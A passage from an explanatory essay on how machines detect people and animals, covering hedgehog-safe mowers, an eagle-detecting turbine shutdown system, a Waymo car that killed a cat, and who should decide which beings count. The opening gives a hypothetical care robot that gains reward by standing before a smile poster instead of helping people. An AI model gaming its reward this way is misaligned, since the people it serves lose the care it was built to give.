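The harm from such errors depends on whether the cue supplies labels or rewards. If it supplies labels, an exaggerated stimulus causes false positives. A car might brake for a huge face on a billboard, for example. If it supplies rewards, the machine can get more reward by seeking out the stimulus. Suppose a care robot is rewarded in proportion to a smile detector's score, and the detector gives 0.7 to a real smile and 0.95 to a poster of one. The robot gets the most reward by standing in front of the poster. Learning a richer concept of a person wouldn't help if the reward still came from the detector.

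### What a machine would have to show

There are now easier ways to get a system to recognise people than training it with a crude detector. Humans can label pictures directly, and SAM3 can already find pedestrians from a one-word prompt. MODEST has the advantage of adapting to a new city without paying anyone to label data, and it detected pedestrians better than a detector trained on human labels from a different dataset. Much stronger evidence would be needed to show that a built-in cue can make a system care about people.

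Testers would first have to check whether the network has learned to detect people or only the cue that the rule uses. Suppose the rule finds 60 of 100 people, and a network trained with it finds those 60 and 2 more. The network finds more people than the rule, but only 2 of the 40 the rule missed, so it has probably learned little more than the rule. If it finds those 60 and 20 more, it has found half of the 40. MODEST's 42% for pedestrians doesn't separate people the rule found from people it missed. The 40 should include people under blankets, in wheelchairs and with their faces covered. The test should also include mannequins, posters and robot arms, which have the cue but aren't people.

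The result would also have to last. If developers had tested the network whose pedestrian detection fell from 4.9% to 0.5% only once, at the start, they would have seen that it was weak but missed the decline. A system that keeps learning after release needs the same test repeatedly, on examples it has never trained on.

Even a system that passed would have shown only that it can recognise people. Neither Ullman's model nor MODEST has a goal or reward that depends on what happens to the people it detects. To test for concern, researchers would have to build a system whose rewards depend on how people seem to be faring, as in Byrnes's sketch, and then give it choices in which helping someone means giving up some other reward. It should still help a person who shows none of the built-in cues, and it should not choose a poster over a real person, even when the poster would give it more reward.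 If the design includes Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting, researchers would also have to show that nothing the system learns can turn that setting negative.

Such experiments may not be very relevant to today's leading systems. Byrnes expects that large language models won't scale to true general intelligence and that researchers will end up with something closer to the brain's design. Asterisk concludes that if he is wrong, his model of the brain doesn't have much to offer AI safety.

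## Which animals and other beings should machines detect, and who decides?

Engineers who test whether a machine recognises people agree on the right answers, but they don't agree on which animals a machine should detect. Many people would want a robot mower to stop for a hedgehog, fewer would want a vacuum cleaner to stop for a spider, and hardly anyone expects a car to brake for a moth. Anyone who builds a machine to spare animals has to decide which ones it should spare, and then find a way to detect them.

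### A vacuum cleaner for ladybirds

Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at a Swiss business school, designed a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a written decision tree that checks whether something is in the robot's path, whether it is an animal and how big it is. Only small animals matter, because the robot can't suck up a cat. To recognise a ladybird, a colour sensor detects red or yellow, a second program measures the size and spacing of the spots, and image recognition identifies the whole animal. Bendel combines all three because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted. He gives no accuracy figures, since the robot was still a design. He built it later, according to *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG*.

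Bendel writes a reason beside each branch of the tree, which makes its moral assumptions easy to inspect. He calls them "crude and simple". His reasons for sparing ladybirds are that people like them, some think they bring luck, and they eat aphids. Some owners want a vacuum cleaner to suck up spiders, and Bendel would allow it, though he admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly idea. Most of these reasons are about what people want, so they don't treat the animal as a moral patient.

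Bendel's students then built a mower, HAPPY HEDGEHOG, in 2019 and 2020. Its thermal camera detects warm objects, and image recognition trained on hundreds of photographs checks whether one is a hedgehog. If it is, the mower stops. *Robots that Spare Animals* reports that the mower identifies hedgehogs "quite accurately" but gives no error rates.

The second stage reduces false alarms but adds misses, as happens whenever two detectors must agree. It keeps the mower from stopping for a sun-warmed stone, but it also lets the mower carry on towards a kitten. A mower that stopped for anything warm would protect both animals but leave some grass uncut. It would still miss a frog, which is about as cool as the lawn.

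### What ordinary mowers do to hedgehogs

*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 mowers sold in Europe on 70 hedgehogs that had died in rescue centres, using four weight classes and three body positions for a total of 216 tests. No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected the youngest hedgehogs, under 200 grams, at all, though some passed over them without visible damage because they lay lower than the blades. With larger hedgehogs, some models always nudged the body and turned away, while others drove over it and in the worst cases disembowelled it.

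Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 mower models on hedgehogs of 250 to 600 grams in a second round of tests, reported in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*. One mower turned away before contact but drove over the hedgehog when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect the mower had detected something else the first time, perhaps their camera. The risk of injury was highest for hedgehogs about 7 centimetres tall. Four models caused no injuries or almost none.

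The first study linked fewer injuries to pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive, but the second found no clear effect of any technical feature it examined. The second analysis is more trustworthy on this point because it allowed for differences between models, whereas the first treated 12 tests of the same mower as independent. Neither study could reproduce a live hedgehog's behaviour. In separate trials with a disarmed mower, live hedgehogs most often stood with their snouts tucked in, a pose a dead hedgehog can't hold, and some ran away.

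The researchers used these results to propose a standard safety test with two sizes of dummy hedgehog. Each dummy faces the mower 60 times, 20 times in each of three positions. The mower fails if its blades injure a dummy even once. To earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label, it must also never drive over one. A gentle bump is allowed, so a mower could pass with a simple collision sensor, without being able to recognise a hedgehog.

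The test would reliably catch dangerous mowers. A mower that injured 3% of hedgehogs would have less than a 3% chance of getting through all 120 trials without an injury. One that injured 1% would have a 30% chance, and a popular model with that injury rate could still injure many hedgehogs. There is also no dummy for the youngest hedgehogs, which every mower in the first study failed to detect.

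Rasmussen and colleagues wanted the test to become part of the European safety standard for robot mowers, but in 2023 it was still a proposal that needed validating. They advise owners to check the lawn first and mow only in daylight, because hedgehogs are active at night. An engineer could use a clock to restrict the mower to daylight hours.

### Stopping a wind turbine for an eagle

The most thoroughly tested animal detector may be IdentiFlight, a camera system that stops wind turbines when an eagle comes near. *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines* explains that eight fixed cameras pick out moving objects, and a steerable pair then measures their distance and takes ten photographs a second. Software classifies each object as an eagle or something else.

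A written rule then determines whether the turbine stops. *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used in Wyoming. Two imaginary cylinders surround each turbine, with radii of 150 and 350 metres. The turbine stops if the software is at least 90% confident that an eagle is inside the inner cylinder. If the eagle is between the inner and outer cylinders, the turbine stops only if the bird's speed and direction would bring it to the turbine within 15 seconds. An eagle flying straight at the turbine at 15 metres per second would trigger the stop at 225 metres.

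Duerr, Parsons and colleagues (2023) checked the system's labels for a year at a Californian wind farm in *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*. Raptor biologists reviewed the photographs without being told the software's answer. The first version of the software compared a bird's estimated size, colours and other hand-designed features with a table. Later versions used a neural network. The percentages below come from the study's counts. The turbines did not stop during the study, so the orders are those the system would have sent.

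| Software | Eagles missed | Other objects taken for eagles | Stop orders for eagles | Stop orders for other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 9% | 15% | 129 | 331 |
| First neural network | 31% | 4% | 58 | 171 |
| Same, with faulty lens seals | 35% | 9% | 368 | 1,456 |
| Network that the features could override | 16% | 23% | 228 | 1,344 |
| Improved network alone | 10% | 16% | 67 | 2,137 |

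The hand-designed version and the improved network made almost the same share of errors, while the first network mostly traded false alarms for misses. The comparison is imperfect because each version ran in different months with different birds present, and the system recorded roughly every second, so one circling eagle could be counted many times. Still, the network showed no clear advantage, unlike in the pedestrian benchmarks, which may be because a golden eagle's wingspan is easier to put in a table than a person's shape.

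Most of the false alarms were ravens, which one winter survey found to be more than 140 times as common as golden eagles in the deserts of southern California. Duerr and colleagues count a stop for a raven as a loss with no benefit. That makes sense if the aim is to protect a rare species, but a raven is probably as capable of suffering as an eagle. Only 13 of the stop orders were for eagles that flew into the space swept by the blades, compared with 298 for other objects, presumably mostly ravens. If individual birds matter for their own sake, some of the stops counted as errors might have been among the system's most useful.

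The evidence that IdentiFlight saves eagles is encouraging but thin. At the Wyoming site, searchers found 18 dead eagles in the four years before the system was fully running and 2 in the following 16 months or so. At a nearby site without it, they found 7 and then 4. After correcting for carcasses that searchers miss, McClure and colleagues estimate that yearly deaths fell from 4.48 to 1.54 at the first site and rose from 1.84 to 3.92 at the other. If deaths would otherwise have risen in the same proportion at both sites, the first should have had

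$$4.48\times\frac{3.92}{1.84}\approx9.5$$

deaths a year, so 1.54 is a fall of about 84%. McClure and colleagues' own figure is 85%, with a range from 12% to 100%. Without the comparison site, the fall would be 66%, so a good part of the effect rests on a handful of carcasses found somewhere else.

An earlier version of the analysis had reported an 82% reduction with a much narrower range. Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, recalculated the reduction as 50%, with a range from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase. McClure and colleagues replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023) that the critics had ignored the comparison site. Both sides accept that stopping turbines could work, and Huso and Dalthorp want several more years of data from several places.

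Stopping turbines to protect eagles can reduce a wind farm's output only slightly. RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* puts the loss at two Tasmanian wind farms at about 1%. Operators' own counts of eagle deaths are a poor substitute for independent searches. The operator of one of these farms said it had gone more than a year and a half without an eagle death, but a compliance report later revealed that a turbine there had killed one in October 2024, within that period.

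### The cat on 16th Street

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat who lived at a corner shop. Waymo said that while the car had stopped for passengers, the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Security footage described by Mission Local (2025) contradicts this, showing the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched beside the tyre and tried to get him out. She stepped back, and within seconds the car drove off. Waymo later said it had left the woman out of its statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame, but this doesn't explain why it said the cat "darted" under the car.

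Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, said that self-driving cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something out of sight still exists. A human driver who had watched the cat go under the car would probably have remembered it. Cummings also said that these cars have no memory. That is too sweeping, because tracking a pedestrian from frame to frame requires some memory. Waymo had not released the car's own video, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the software missed the cat, detected it and then dropped it, or kept track of it and drove off anyway.

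Each possibility needs a different fix, but more sensors underneath the car would cover all of them. The shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, asked for these and told KQED (2025), "That could have been a child in front." The Cruise and Zoox incidents support him. A short-range sensor that held a stationary car in place might have helped in those incidents, and it would have protected the cat too. The car could also have used the woman as evidence, since a person reaching under a parked car usually has a reason. A rule to wait until someone has checked would need only a pedestrian detector that recognises crouching.

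Officials argued mostly about who controls the cars. Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution asking California to let counties decide whether robotaxis may operate. Two state agencies now issue the permits, and cities have no say. Fielder told The New York Times (*Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco*, 2025) that a human driver can say sorry or be tracked down by the police, but "here, there is no one to hold accountable." Mayor Daniel Lurie defended Waymo as "incredibly safe". Both could be right, because Lurie was talking about how often people get hurt and Fielder about what happens afterwards.

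Nobody knows whether Waymo's cars kill more or fewer animals per mile than human drivers do. A few reported cases can reveal a fault in the cars but are not enough to establish a rate. The city doesn't count the animals that cars kill, though its animal control agency estimates that there are hundreds each year. During one week that November, the agency's cooler held 12 cats thought to have been killed on the road. A Waymo car also killed a small dog in the city in May 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*. Another struck an unleashed dog about a week after KitKat died, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

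### Counting animals and putting people first

The philosopher Peter Singer and his colleague Yip Fai Tse argue in *AI ethics* (2022) that if animals matter morally and AI affects them, the ethics of AI has to cover them. The logic is hard to fault, and few people would deny either premise outright. Singer and Tse think that people who write about AI ethics have overlooked animals. For *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (2023), they reviewed more than 200 papers and books and found that 7 discussed animals. Of 72 official statements of AI principles, only the Serbian government's did. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* likewise concludes that the field has largely ignored animals.

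Deciding to include animals doesn't settle how much they should count. The usual case for putting people first is that a person generally loses more by dying, including plans, relationships and decades of life. A car's designers also have special duties to the passengers and pedestrians whose lives depend on it. A practical argument is that every species added to a car's list of reasons to brake brings more false alarms, and hard braking can injure people. Germany's ethics rules rank people above animals, and the deer example in *Perception Simplex* depends on a similar judgment.

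However, an absolute ranking would require a car to hit an animal rather than put a person at even slight risk. Suppose braking hard for a dog has a 90% chance of saving it and a one-in-10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in the car behind. If no benefit to an animal can outweigh a risk to a person, the car must hit the dog. Someone who allows any trade-off would brake if saving the dog matters more than 1/9,000 as much as preventing a serious human injury. Most dog owners, and probably most drivers, would brake.

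Conflicts between human and animal safety are also rarer than the argument implies. No person would have been in danger if the Waymo car had waited another minute for KitKat, and nobody is at risk when a mower turns away from a hedgehog. Even a strict human-first rule does not justify ignoring animals in those situations. Ranking people above animals matters mainly on fast roads, where stopping is dangerous.

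### What a list leaves out

A machine that has to rank what it might hit needs a standard for what counts, and a written list is the most transparent kind. For example, anyone can look up and object to the decision to leave animals out of the nuScenes scores. If a listed animal dies, investigators can ask whether the detector or the rule failed.

A list is wrong if the moral judgment behind it is wrong, and people still disagree about which beings have interests. Scientists dispute whether insects feel anything. A list that includes ladybirds and leaves out spiders reflects which animals people like rather than evidence of feeling, because nobody has shown that ladybirds feel more. A list could also exclude a kind of animal for decades after the evidence had changed, because nobody had reviewed it.

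Detection adds another source of error. Sentience isn't visible, so a detector has to rely on signs such as warmth, movement or a familiar outline, and these may be unreliable even when the list of beings to protect is right. For example, Bendel's vacuum cleaner was designed to spare ladybirds, but some ladybirds are black with red spots, and it would suck them up if it spared only insects that were mostly red or yellow.

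Designers could avoid writing a list of beings to detect by letting a network learn from human behaviour, but it would learn people's habits whether or not they are defensible. Suppose the drivers in its training data braked for nine dogs in ten but only one pigeon in ten. The network would probably brake for few pigeons, though nobody at the company had decided that pigeons don't matter. Part of the habit is sensible, since pigeons usually fly away. Training on the drivers' behaviour alone wouldn't separate that reason from indifference, so the network might also fail to brake for an injured bird that can't fly. Designers would have to test one species after another to find such failures. Tse (2025), in *AI’s Innate Bias Against Animals*, considers chatbots and robots a setback for animal welfare so far, but thinks they could become a step forward.

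Appearance is an even worse guide to artificial minds. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain who is very probably conscious. To make her goals safe, her developers deceive her, erase her memories and cause her distress, which they think would seriously wrong her. Emma would look like any other rack of servers, and a shop mannequin looks human but has no interests, so no camera could sort them correctly. A machine that might damage Emma's hardware would need a record of what was running on it. Nobody has built such an emulation, and Singer and Tse point out that writers on AI ethics already discuss hypothetical conscious machines far more often than animals.

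### Who should write the list?

Bendel would leave much of this decision to makers and buyers. He compares animal-friendly robots to fair-trade and organic goods, which people can choose if they share the values behind them. That works fairly well inside a home, though not for spiders. It works less well outdoors, because a hedgehog may cross several gardens in a night and meet mowers whose owners never thought about hedgehogs when choosing them. Makers have the technical knowledge and can act quickly. IdentiFlight's maker told a conference in Tasmania that it plans to "grow our species list" to cover bats and birds that migrate at night. But needless stops cost a maker or its customers money, so the maker has a reason to keep the list short.

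Standards bodies are good at turning a vague aim into something testable, as the hedgehog proposal does with its dummies and 120 trials. But they depend heavily on the industry they regulate. When Rasmussen and colleagues asked manufacturers for mowers, only two supplied any, and most of the second round took place at the headquarters of one of them, Husqvarna. The results include injuries by Husqvarna's own models, so its involvement doesn't discredit them, but it suggests how much a standard can depend on who is willing to help. A test also favours animals that someone can imitate with a dummy, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide which animals matter.

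A legislature has that authority and can attach penalties. US law protects bald and golden eagles, which is a large part of why wind companies pay for cameras that look for eagles and not for ravens. Under the permits described in *Incidental eagle carcass detection can contribute to fatality estimation*, a company may get permission for up to 30 years to operate turbines that sometimes kill eagles, but it must monitor the deaths, and the government checks compliance every five years. The law regulates the number of dead eagles, so companies can change their detectors without waiting for a new statute. However, lawmakers move slowly and respond to popular animals.

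The most sensible arrangement is probably for legislators to decide which beings machines must detect and when people take priority, with a fixed date for reviewing the list. Standards bodies would write the tests, and makers would choose how to pass them. Makers should also have to report every animal their machines are known to have hit, including unlisted ones, because reviewers would otherwise have little evidence about those.
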